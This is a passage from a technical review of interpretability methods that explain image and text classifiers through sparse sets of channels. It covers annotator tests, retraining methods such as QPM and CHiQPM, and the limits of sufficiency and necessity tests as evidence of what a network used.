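Wong and colleagues also tested whether the lists help people anticipate what a classifier will do. They used a robust ResNet-50, because pictures of what its channels respond to are easier to read than a standard network's. Its sparse layer had 57.65% accuracy and used an average of 39 channels per class.

For each task, the researchers picked a target class and drew five channels at random from those whose weight for the class was more than 5% of the largest. Annotators saw each channel's weight on a scale of 0 to 100 and a synthetic image generated to activate the channel strongly. They chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. An answer was correct if the classifier gave that photograph the highest probability for the target class. Each final layer had 1,000 tasks, drawn from 100 classes, with up to five annotators per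 task.

| Correct photograph | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belongs to the target class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The annotators were not told the name of the target class, so they could not rely on knowing what a quill or a zebra looks like. Both layers use the same channels, so the difference can't come from one network having clearer patterns than the other. Wong and colleagues also drew the three photographs from the same percentile ranges of target-class probability for each layer, to make the tasks similarly hard. The last row of the table is the most informative because annotators could predict which photograph the sparse classifier would choose even when that photograph showed something other than the target class.

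The design does not control for how much of each classifier the annotators saw. Five channels out of about 39 probably account for a sizeable part of a sparse score, while a dense layer may have hundreds of channels above the 5% cut-off. The dense layer's low result may therefore reflect missing information as well as confusing patterns. Both are drawbacks for someone who wants a short explanation, but they have different remedies.

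The annotators were also predicting two different classifiers. The 63.0% measures how well they could predict the sparse classifier's choices from five channels. The researchers report no test of whether the sparse list helps people predict the original network, which would require showing annotators the sparse layer's channels and scoring their answers against the dense layer's choices.

### Tracing biases and errors

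The paper's most persuasive use of a sparse layer is on text. Wong and colleagues examined two versions of the language model BERT trained to detect toxic comments. BERT's final features take the place of pooled activations, and the researchers described each feature by the words that raise or lower it most.

Earlier work had found that the first version, Toxic-BERT, treats mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, but measuring this bias had required comments labelled with the groups they mentioned. The sparse layer makes the bias visible without such labels. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities make up 27% of the words describing the features the sparse layer uses to detect toxicity, compared with 7.5% for the ten features with the largest weights in the dense layer.

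Debiased-BERT is a version trained to remove this bias. In its sparse layer, identity words rarely count towards toxicity, but they make up 43% of the words describing features that count against it. This suggested that an identity word could make a toxic comment look harmless. Wong and colleagues tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse classifier had correctly labelled toxic. The sparse classifier then labelled 74.4% of the altered comments non-toxic, and the original Debiased-BERT labelled 62.2% of them non-toxic.

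The second figure connects the finding to the original model, but it would be stronger with a baseline. The researchers chose comments that the sparse classifier had labelled correctly, and they don't say how many of these the original model called toxic before the change. Some of the score changes are also small. In the three printed examples, the toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the 0.5 threshold, and falls to between 0.45 and 0.49.

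Sparse layers also make individual mistakes easier to trace. In the robust ResNet-50, 26% of the sparse classifier's errors disappear if a single channel is set to zero. Wong and colleagues showed annotators some of these images next to a synthetic picture of the channel responsible, without naming any class. The annotators judged the pattern present in 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen channel. In those 71%, the channel seems to have detected something that was really in the image, but the classifier counted it towards the wrong class. The test doesn't establish whether the original network makes the same errors for the same reason.

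### Explaining a network or replacing it

Each class's list of channels is exact for the sparse classifier itself, because the class score is a constant plus 20 to 30 terms, one for each listed channel. Changing the pooled activation of any other channel leaves that score unchanged. Explaining why the classifier chose sheep over goat requires both classes' lists. At 25 channels per class, the layer has 25,000 nonzero weights, an average of about 12 per channel, so the classifier as a whole may still use nearly all 2,048 channels.

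This exactness does not carry over to the original network. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) use a similar method, fitting nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and clusters to the features of language models. They write that their explanations are faithful to the new classifier and not to the neural model, whose predictions can differ.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes accuracy, which compares a simple model's predictions with the true labels, from fidelity, which compares them with the predictions of the model it is meant to explain. Wong and colleagues report accuracy throughout but no overall rate of agreement between the sparse and dense layers. With accuracies of 74.03% and 72.24%, the two classifiers could agree on anywhere from 46% to 98% of the images. The true rate is probably towards the upper end, since both use the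 same channels and learned from the same labels, but it would be easy to measure directly.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) compares a language model's outputs before and after replacing a dense layer with a sparse one. Both versions continue 512 snippets of text, and the paper counts how many continuations are still identical after each additional word. The equivalent for an image classifier would be to count the images that the dense and sparse layers assign to the same class, with a separate count for images the original network misclassifies.

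Even if the two layers usually agree, they may rely on different channels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that replacing only the final layer can change which features a classifier relies on. In one experiment, a network was trained on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, where 95% of the birds had a background that matched their type. The network relied heavily on the background, and its accuracy was only 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. The researchers then fitted a new final layer, with an L1 penalty, on images in which every combination was equally common, and accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. The channels were the same as before, but the new classifier relied more on the bird.

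That change was deliberate, and the new layer learned from different data. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is closer to the present case because overall accuracy hardly changed. When an image's shape and texture suggest different classes, a standard ResNet-50 chooses the shape's class in 21.4% of the images it assigns to either one. Refitting its final layer on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet pictures and versions with altered textures raised that share to 30.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.0% to 74.5%. Wong and colleagues train on ordinary images, so their new layers may shift less, but similar accuracy doesn't rule out a shift.

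Redundancy between channels makes such shifts possible. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) fitted linear layers to random subsets of the final channels of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Layers fitted to a random 20% of the channels came within 5% of the full set's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and different random subsets did about equally well. The share needed depends on the task. A tenth of the channels was enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but reaching that level on 102 kinds of flower took 80%. If many subsets work, finding one that works is weak evidence that the original layer depended on it.

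Suppose two channels respond to wool, and their activations rise and fall together on nearly all training photographs. The original layer might give most of its weight to the first. If the second predicts the label slightly better, the sparse layer could keep only the second. The two classifiers would then agree on almost every photograph, but the sparse layer's list of channels for sheep would include one that the original network barely used.

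Wong and colleagues suggest that the order in which channels enter the path as the penalty weakens may indicate how useful each one is within the standard network. But the path, like the μ-lasso's weights, depends only on the activations and the labels. Fitting the new layer to the original class scores instead of the labels would tie the path to the network's own decisions, and the remaining error would show how much of those decisions a short list of channels can reproduce.

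A sparse final layer also simplifies only the last of ResNet-50's 50 layers. The other 49 are still dense, and the new weights don't show how those layers compute each channel on the list. Annotators and researchers have to infer what a channel responds to from synthetic images or from the photographs that activate it most. To make the earlier computation readable, researchers would have to make it sparse too, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes for language models trained to be sparse from the start.

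## Networks retrained so that few channels decide each class

Limiting the final layer to about five unchanged channels per class lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points. The network had learned its channels for a dense final layer, and few of them can identify a class with little help from others. Researchers have tried changing the channels, either by tying each one to one or a few classes during training or by fixing a sparse final layer first and then training the channels to fit it.

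### Gates indexed by the class label

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang and colleagues place a matrix of gates $G$ after the last convolutional layer, with a row for each class and a column for each channel. When a training image shows a sheep, the sheep row multiplies the channels, so only the channels assigned to sheep reach the final layer. The loss is

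$$\min_{\theta,\,G}\; \text{CE}(y, \hat y) + \lambda_1\, \text{CE}(y, \hat y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, \psi\big(\max(0,\; \lVert G \rVert_1 - g)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\hat y$ for the ordinary prediction, $\hat y^G$ for the prediction with gates, and CE for the cross-entropy with the true label $y$. The last term penalises the sum of all the gates once it exceeds a limit $g$, and $\psi$ can be any norm. Gates lie between 0 and 1, and each channel's largest gate must equal 1, so no channel can be closed for every class. The penalty therefore reduces the number of classes each channel serves without closing any channel completely.

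Minimising all three terms at once works poorly, because the gated pass blocks most channels and so produces a much weaker gradient than the ordinary pass. Liang and colleagues instead alternate between ordinary epochs, which train the network's weights without gates, and gated epochs. In a gated epoch, they take a gradient step on the gates, divide each channel's gates by the largest of them, clip the results to between 0 and 1, and update the network's weights. If a channel's gates are 0.8 for sheep, 0.4 for goat and −0.1 for banana after the gradient step, they become 1, 0.5 and 0. On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three is gated.

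The gated pass is easier than ordinary classification because the open gates reveal the label. The final layer could learn to predict "sheep" whenever only the sheep channels carry a signal, so the ordinary epochs are essential. The gates don't directly weaken any channel's response to sheep, since a channel that is closed for sheep gets no gradient from gated sheep images. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that the same weights have to work with and without gates, which is easiest if the closed channels hardly respond to sheep. At test time the label is unknown, so they run the network without gates.

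| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Gated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| Six kinds of animal (PASCAL VOC) | ResNet-152 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

Retrained networks keep their accuracy when they have more channels than classes. On CIFAR-10, the gates add up to 1.0 per channel, so each of the 64 channels belongs to essentially one class, and each class has about six channels. ResNet-18 has only 512 channels for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its gates add up to about 1.6 per channel, which gives each class the equivalent of 0.8 channels on average.

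Liang and colleagues measure how well training separates the classes by computing the mutual information between each channel's pooled activation and membership in a class, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about membership. They take each channel's highest value across the classes and average these over channels. On CIFAR-10, gated training raises the average from 0.112 to 0.160.

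Removing the channels with a gate above 0.5 for "plane" stops the gated network from recognising planes. A standard network still recognises planes after losing the 10% of its channels that respond most to them. The two removals are about equal in size, but the standard network's channels were chosen by activation. Choosing them by their effect on the plane score might have done more damage.

### Penalising activity outside a class's top channels

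Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, use no gates. They keep a running total $D_{c,k}$ of how strongly channel $k$ has responded to images of class $c$, and call the $K$ channels with the highest totals the class's elite, $E_c$. The loss adds a penalty on every other channel's activity:

$$\text{CE} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{k \notin E_{c_i}} \frac{D_{c_i,k}}{D_{c_i,(K)}}\; A_{i,k}$$

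$A_{i,k}$ is channel $k$'s average absolute activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the image's class, and $D_{c_i,(K)}$ is the lowest total within the elite. Each training step uses one batch to update the totals, rank the channels again, compute the penalty and adjust the network's weights. The penalty is an L1 penalty on activations instead of weights, with a different strength for each class and channel.

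Suppose the elite has ten channels and the tenth has a total of 50 for sheep. The penalty per unit of activation is then 0.9 for a channel with a total of 45 and 0.1 for a channel with a total of 5. The penalty is strongest for channels just outside the elite, which opens a gap between them and the elite.

The penalty doesn't stop classes from sharing channels, because it never applies to a channel that is in every class's elite. Kasioumis and colleagues want this kind of sharing. One of their datasets has three classes of road scene (forest road, highway and street), and trees appear in all of them, so they prefer one shared tree channel to three separate ones.

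The penalty was applied to the last convolutional layer of a pretrained VGG16, and all layers were trained. On the road scenes, accuracy was 89.5% with the penalty and 87.5% without it. On images of six kinds of animal, it was 89.2% with the penalty and 86.5% without it. Two other methods for making activations sparse reached about 92% on the animals.

The evidence on class separation is indirect. Kasioumis and colleagues recorded each channel as on or off and fitted a decision tree to predict the network's output from these values. On the road scenes, the tree matched 89.9% of the network's decisions using 12 channels when the network was trained with the penalty, and 82.4% using 44 channels when it was trained without it. On the animals, the tree matched 72.7% using 26 channels with the penalty and 57.7% using 54 without it, so even the better tree mispredicted more than a quarter of the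 network's decisions. Removing a class's elite channels would test more directly whether the network's decisions for that class depend on them.

### Fine-tuning the channels to a sparse final layer

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues object to class-specific channels. If a channel is active only for sheep, it may simply detect sheep, and listing it as the reason for the answer "sheep" explains little. A network with fewer channels than classes also can't give every class its own channel.

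*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) fits a sparse final layer to each of the two sets of trained ResNet-50 weights in the PyTorch software library. With the newer set, the layer reaches 66% accuracy on ImageNet using an average of 1.1 channels per class, compared with 58% and 4.7 channels for the older set. Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that the newer set's channels already detect whole classes. In that case, most of the decision happens before the final layer, and the list of channels for each class does not describe it.

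The SLDD-Model ("sparse low-dimensional decision") from *Take 5* therefore makes classes share channels. It uses 50 channels in total and an average of at most five per class. With 200 classes, each channel contributes to about 20 of them on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues build the model in four steps.

First, they train a dense network with an extra term in the loss, which rewards channels for responding to different parts of the image:

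$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = -\sum_{p} \max_k \left( \text{softmax}_p(A_k)\; \frac{z_k}{\max z}\; \frac{|w_{\hat c,k}|}{\lVert w_{\hat c} \rVert} \right)$$

The softmax over the positions $p$ turns channel $k$'s grid of activations into shares that add up to one. The other two factors give more influence to channels that are strongly active and have a large weight for the predicted class $\hat c$. Only the largest value at each position counts, so two channels that peak in the same place contribute less than two that peak in different places.

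Next, they select the 50 channels one at a time. They run glm-saga, the solver from Wong and colleagues, with a group penalty until a new channel enters the model, add that channel to the set, and repeat. In the third step, they fit an elastic-net path to the selected channels and choose a solution with an average of at most five nonzero weights per class. Finally, they freeze these weights and train the rest of the network so that the channels adapt to their classes.

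| Dataset | Classes | Dense layer, 2,048 channels | 50 channels, before fine-tuning | 50 channels, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 93.6% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| CUB-2011 (birds) | 200 | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| NABirds | 555 | 84.4% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1% | 44.8% | 72.8% |

Fine-tuning adds 0.3 to 2.3 points of accuracy on the four smaller datasets and 28 points on ImageNet, where each channel is shared by about 100 classes. The model keeps 97 to 100% of a conventionally trained network's accuracy on the smaller datasets and about 96% on ImageNet.

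The fine-tuned network reaches 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the dense network, when it can use all 2,048 channels but still averages at most five per class. Limiting each class to a few channels therefore barely reduces accuracy once the channels can adapt. Accuracy falls when all classes must share the same 50 channels.

### From penalties to exact counts

The SLDD-Model's lists still have the drawbacks of a penalty. The strength $\lambda$ controls only the average number of channels per class, so one class may have two channels and another nine. The weights can also be so unequal that one channel dominates, which makes the list less informative than its length suggests. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock and colleagues measure the share of the total absolute contribution to the predicted class that comes from the largest single contribution. On ImageNet this share is 47.3% for the SLDD-Model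 and 3.2% for a dense layer.

Q-SENN restricts each weight to $+\alpha$, $-\alpha$ or zero. Norrenbrock and colleagues take the least penalised solution on the path and keep its largest weights across all classes, exactly five per class on average. They set $\alpha$ to the average size of the kept weights, fine-tune the channels, fit the layer again, and repeat the cycle. The largest contribution falls to 30.7% of the total, and accuracy on ImageNet rises from 72.7% to 74.3%. The total number of weights is now exact, but the number per class still varies widely.

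QPM drops the penalty altogether. In that paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues choose channels and assign them to classes in a single quadratic programme, an optimisation problem whose objective contains products of the unknowns. The unknowns are all 0 or 1: $s_k$ is 1 if channel $k$ is selected, and $w_{c,k}$ is 1 if it is assigned to class $c$. The objective is

$$\max_{s,\,W}\;\; \sum_{c,k} a_{c,k}\, w_{c,k}\, s_k \;-\; \sum_{k,l} r_{k,l}\, s_k\, s_l \;+\; \sum_k b_k\, s_k$$

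subject to

$$\sum_k s_k = 50, \qquad \sum_k w_{c,k}\, s_k = 5 \;\text{ for every class } c, \qquad \sum_k w_{c,k}\, w_{c',k}\, s_k < 5 \;\text{ for every two classes}$$

The first term rewards a match between channels and classes, measured by $a_{c,k}$, the correlation between channel $k$'s pooled activation and the label for class $c$. The second discourages redundancy, since $r_{k,l}$ is high if channels $k$ and $l$ correlate with the same classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues set the smaller values of $r_{k,l}$ to zero. The third favours channels that respond to a small area of the image when active. The last constraint stops two classes from having identical lists of channels, which would make them impossible to tell apart.

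A small case shows what the second term does. Suppose the programme has to select three of four channels and assign two each to sheep and goat, with these correlations:

| Channel | Sheep | Goat |
|---|---|---|
| Wool | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Fleece | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Horns | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Beard | 0 | 0.15 |

On the first term alone, the best choice is wool, fleece and horns. Wool and fleece are assigned to sheep, horns and wool to goat, and the correlations add up to 1.70. But wool and fleece correlate with the two classes in almost the same proportions, so $r$ is close to 1 for this pair, and the double sum counts the pair twice and subtracts about 2. Wool, horns and beard add up to 1.65 and include no near-duplicates, so they score higher overall. Wool and horns are then assigned to sheep, and horns and beard to goat, so the two lists differ in one channel.

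The problem is too large to solve with every constraint in place. Norrenbrock and colleagues first solve it with only the total number of assignments fixed, then add the other constraints for the classes that violate them and solve again. This takes up to four hours for birds or cars and about 11 for ImageNet. A three-day search improved the objective by 0.5% on the birds, but the resulting networks were 0.1 points less accurate. The objective is only a proxy for how well the channels will work after fine-tuning, so solving it more exactly has little value.

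After fine-tuning, a class score is the sum of five pooled activations, each with a weight of 1, with no bias term. The table shows the accuracy of the whole series on ResNet-50, including CHiQPM, a 2025 extension of QPM.

| Method | Channels per class | Birds (CUB-2011) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer, channels unchanged | 5 on average | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
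| SLDD-Model | 5 on average | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 5 on average | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | exactly 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | exactly 5 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

Giving every class exactly the same number of channels improves accuracy only modestly. When Norrenbrock and colleagues let QPM use five channels per class on average, with a bias to compensate for shorter lists, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.3% on the birds and from 91.8% to 91.6% on the cars. They don't consider the difference on the cars significant. The stronger reason for exact counts is that they make the lists easy to compare. If every class has five channels of equal weight, a reader can see how two classes differ by finding the channels they don't share. With unequal weights, two classes can have nearly the same list and differ mainly in their biases.

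An exact count also lets the researcher set the length of the list directly, without searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it, but the researcher still has to choose that length. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose five because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, not from any measurement of the classes, so a class that two channels could identify still gets five.

QPM also can't use a channel as evidence against a class. Norrenbrock and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every bird species but one has a black beak. A single negative weight on the black-beak channel for that species would capture the difference, but QPM might have to assign the channel to every other species.

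### Class pairs that differ in one channel

Two lists are easiest to compare when they share four of their five channels, but QPM produces few such pairs. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, add a constraint to create more. They find the classes that correlate with the most similar channels and take half as many pairs as there are classes. The programme must then give each of these pairs exactly four channels in common:

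$$\sum_k w_{c,k}\, w_{c',k}\, s_k = 4$$

Once they have a first solution, they relax this so that other pairs can make up the required number.

The constraint makes fine-tuning harder. If sheep and goat share four channels, a change in any of the four moves both scores equally, so the cross-entropy acts almost entirely on the fifth. In a small example with three classes, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculate that its gradient is about 4,000 times as large as that of the shared channels. Training then pushes the fifth channel to respond to anything typical of sheep instead of the one pattern that sets sheep apart. Their remedy is a further loss term:

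$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = -\,\frac{\bar z_{\text{assigned}} - \bar z_{\text{other}}}{\max z}$$

Here $\bar z_{\text{assigned}}$ is the average pooled activation of the true class's five channels, and $\bar z_{\text{other}}$ is the average over the remaining 45. All five assigned channels are pushed up equally, while the others are pushed down. CHiQPM also passes the channels through a rectifier, so weak responses become exactly zero.

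On the bird photographs, this term reduces the share of nonzero pooled activations from 39.9% to 22.3%, with accuracy unchanged at 85.3%. An L1 penalty on all activations reduces the share to 31.3%. Applying the L1 penalty only to the unassigned channels, much as Elite BackProp does, reduces it to 26.4% but lowers accuracy to 85.1%. Penalties are therefore still useful for making activations sparse, even where exact counts have replaced them for the weights.

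CHiQPM can also output several classes when its prediction is uncertain, by adding others that share its most active channels. To include the right bird about 88% of the time, it outputs 1.22 classes on average, close to the 1.16 of a standard method that doesn't use the channels. At 95%, CHiQPM averages 9.05 classes and the standard method 2.41, so sets that follow the explanation are much larger when the required reliability is high.

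### New channels on a frozen backbone

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) keeps the large network fixed and trains a small one on top of it, whereas the methods above all retrain the large network. The large network, or backbone, is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, which represents each image patch as 768 numbers. The small network, called an adapter, converts these into 512 new channels and averages each channel over the image. QPM's programme then selects 50 of the channels and assigns five to each class, and the adapter trains again with that assignment fixed. Two L1 penalties, one on the activation grids and one on the pooled activations, discourage responses to the background.

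Because the backbone never changes, Zimmermann and colleagues can compute its outputs once and reuse them. An epoch takes 6 seconds, compared with 40 for a QPM built on ResNet-50.

| Method | Birds | Cars | Activation on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the image | 87.9% | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| Adapter with dense final layer | 78.1% | 92.9% | 32.7% |
| Adapter with SLDD selection | 84.6% | 92.9% | 78.0% |
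| Adapter with Q-SENN selection | 85.4% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-50 QPM | 82.9% | 92.1% | 82.9% |

The last column is the share of the predicted class's weighted activation that falls on the bird or within one patch of its outline. The bird photographs are uncropped here, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those in the earlier table.

Replacing the penalised fit with exact counts helps more here than on ResNet-50, with a gain of 3.7 points over the SLDD selection on the birds. DINO-QPM also beats its own dense version by ten points, which is surprising because its final layer has far fewer weights. Sparsity in that layer probably explains only part of the gain. Much of it may come from suppressing the background, since Zimmermann and colleagues find that accuracy rises substantially as they strengthen the L1 penalty on the activation grids.

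A version with four channels per class and 40 in total is just as accurate. The choice of backbone matters much more, because accuracy on the birds is only 37.1% with the original DINO in place of DINOv2. The lead over the linear layer may be smaller than it looks, because the original DINOv2 evaluation reported a higher accuracy by using the outputs of several layers.

### Which network the list explains

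The models from the SLDD-Model to DINO-QPM compute each class score directly from a short list of channels, as Wong and colleagues' sparse classifiers do. If two QPM classes share four channels, the gap between their scores is the difference between two pooled activations. This makes some errors predictable. One QPM trained on ImageNet distinguishes a Rottweiler from a Doberman only by a head channel for each breed. In the photographs that Norrenbrock and colleagues show, it confuses the breeds when the head is hidden or at an awkward angle. They picked these examples to illustrate the point, but a list of channels that didn't determine the decision would give no reason to expect this kind of mistake.

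Someone who can choose the network can also use the retrained one instead of the original, so that its channel lists explain the decisions people will act on. On ImageNet, CHiQPM is 0.8 points less accurate than the dense layer.

In QPM, only the channels on a class's list can add to its score. The gated networks and Elite BackProp don't guarantee this, because their final layers stay dense and Liang and colleagues remove the gates before testing, so their lists have to be checked by ablation. Even QPM's list doesn't show what each channel responds to. Norrenbrock and colleagues built MonoQPM because one channel can respond to unrelated patterns.

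The lists are much weaker evidence about how a network already in use makes its decisions. Like the μ-lasso, QPM selects channels that are associated with the labels, whether or not the original network relied on them, and fine-tuning then changes those channels. DINO-QPM leaves its backbone unchanged, but its 50 channels come from its adapter, and a different classifier built on DINOv2 may not compute similar ones.

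*Q-SENN* compares retrained and conventional networks on TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which each species has its own kind of background during training and a random one at test time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 classifies 39.4% of the test images correctly. With a sparse final layer on its unchanged channels, it gets 36.0%, so sparsity alone does not reduce the reliance on backgrounds. The retrained networks, the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, reach 64.1% and 67.3%.

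The conventional network and Q-SENN score similarly on the ordinary bird photographs, at 86.7% and 85.9%. Someone who used Q-SENN's channels to explain the conventional network could therefore miss its reliance on backgrounds, because retraining had removed much of that reliance from Q-SENN.

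## Whether a sparse set shows what the network used

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the network computed to reach its decision. A faithful list of channels for "sheep" contains the channels whose activity produced the sheep score in the intact network. No single measurement establishes this for a network with thousands of channels, so researchers rely on tests that a faithful list should pass, although an unfaithful list can pass many of them too.

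### Sufficiency, necessity and fit

A set of channels is sufficient if the kept channels alone reproduce the decision, and necessary if removing them destroys it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measures both for the features of an input. The same two differences work for a set $S$ of channels:

$$\text{Suff} = P(x) - P(x;\ \text{keep } S), \qquad \text{Comp} = P(x) - P(x;\ \text{remove } S)$$

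Here $P(x)$ is the probability of the class that the intact network predicts. A good set gives a small first difference and a large second difference, which the paper calls comprehensiveness. The paper averages each difference over several list lengths, from 5% to 50% of the features, so that the result depends less on any one length.

Papers often use "faithfulness" for something narrower than the definition above. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits in language models, where a circuit is a set of connections instead of channels. Its faithfulness score measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This score measures only the degree of sufficiency, because two systems can produce the same probabilities through different computations. The paper measures necessity separately, as the model's accuracy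 after removing the circuit, which should be close to zero if the circuit is necessary. It also compares each circuit with 100 random ones of the same size, a control that several channel-selection papers lack.

A surrogate model's fit to the network's outputs is weaker evidence of what the network used than sufficiency is. A sufficiency test runs the kept channels through the network's later layers, whereas a surrogate regression replaces those layers with a weighted sum. A good fit shows that this sum predicts the output on the images tested.

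Agreement rates can also flatter a set or a surrogate when the class is rare. Zhang therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose the network classifies 10 of 1,000 images as "sheep". One set of channels also classifies 10 images as "sheep", including five of the network's 10. Another set classifies none as "sheep". Both sets agree with the network on 990 images, or 99%, but kappa is 0.49 for the first set and 0 for the second.

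### The argument from a small set

The argument for reading a sparse set of channels as an explanation is that this small set reproduces the network's output and no smaller set does, so the network used that set.

Researchers can test the first premise directly, but they rarely establish the second. Penalised training produces a short list of channels but does not prove that it is the shortest, and the length of the list depends on the penalty. The evidence from language models is not encouraging. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits, some synthetic and others discovered in trained models. One of the tests was for minimality, meaning that every part of the circuit is needed. The synthetic circuits did well, but only two of the discovered circuits passed the minimality test.

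Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Take a network with two neurons, $p$ and $q$, whose values on some image are both 1. Two more neurons and the score depend on them:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(p), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(q - p), \qquad \text{score} = u + v$$

In the intact network, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0, so the score is 1 and all of it comes through $p$ and $u$. The table shows what happens when a researcher keeps only some of the neurons and sets the others to zero.

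| Neurons kept | $p$ | $q$ | $u$ | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $p$ and $u$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $q$ and $v$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $p$, $q$ and $v$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping $q$ and $v$ reproduces the score as exactly as keeping $p$ and $u$ does, although $v$ was inactive in the intact network. It became active because setting $p$ to zero removed the signal that suppressed it. Both sets have two neurons, and no single neuron gives a score above zero, so both premises hold for each set. An objective that combines the match to the output with the number of neurons kept gives the two sets the same value, even though only $p$ and $u$ describe the original computation.

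A necessity test doesn't help, because removing $p$ and $u$ is the same experiment as keeping $q$ and $v$. The score stays at 1, so the pair the network used looks unnecessary. Removing $u$ alone (last row) lowers the score to 0. Removing both does less damage because removing $p$ switches on the backup. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reviews earlier findings of similar behaviour in language models, where some components take over when others are ablated.

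Recording the intact network's activations distinguishes the two sets. Neuron $v$ had an activation of zero, so it added nothing to the score. A researcher can also remove $p$ while holding $v$ at its recorded value, and the score then falls to 0. The objective that selects the set includes neither check.

### How many sets can pass

In a very small network, researchers can count all the sets that reproduce the output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit by removing all other neurons and connections, and found 85 that were perfectly accurate. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

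Many of these circuits probably overlap heavily, since adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit makes another valid circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a different explanation. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less unused capacity. A classifier with 1,000 classes has many tasks, but it also has far more neurons than the networks they tested, and in the single-task experiments the number of explanations grew steeply with network size.

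Yavuz found that separate sets of neurons in trained language models could each change the same answer. The models answered two-step questions. In one, the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar, a character in *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the question about the intermediate step alone. This often made the model give the intermediate answer instead. Yavuz then measured the effect of overwriting each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. Overwriting all 12 neurons changed the answer on 28 questions, and for 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it too.

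Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a narrow margin between the two answers and for 4 of 13 with a wide one, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. If image classifiers behave the same way, a short list of channels will most often have alternatives when the decision is close, and close decisions are often the ones people want explained. However, Yavuz tested whether a set can change an answer, but not whether it can reproduce the answer on its own.

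How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a dispute over interventions that activate "dormant pathways", the same problem as neuron $v$ above. Critics argued that the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism, while defenders replied that they still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. By the defenders' standard, $q$ and $v$ are a useful set because they are enough to obtain the score, even though the set does not correctly identify what produced it.

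Different sets might also be minor variations on one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses a study in which structurally distinct circuits implemented the same computation. However, the paper's own circuits, found under different but defensible choices of analysis, were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds two short lists of channels for the sheep class therefore has to test whether they behave alike on new images.

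### Silent neurons in VGG16

Khakzar and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in a real image classifier, VGG16. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they selected neurons, keeping 10% of the network, and counted how many of them had an activation of zero when the intact network processed the image.

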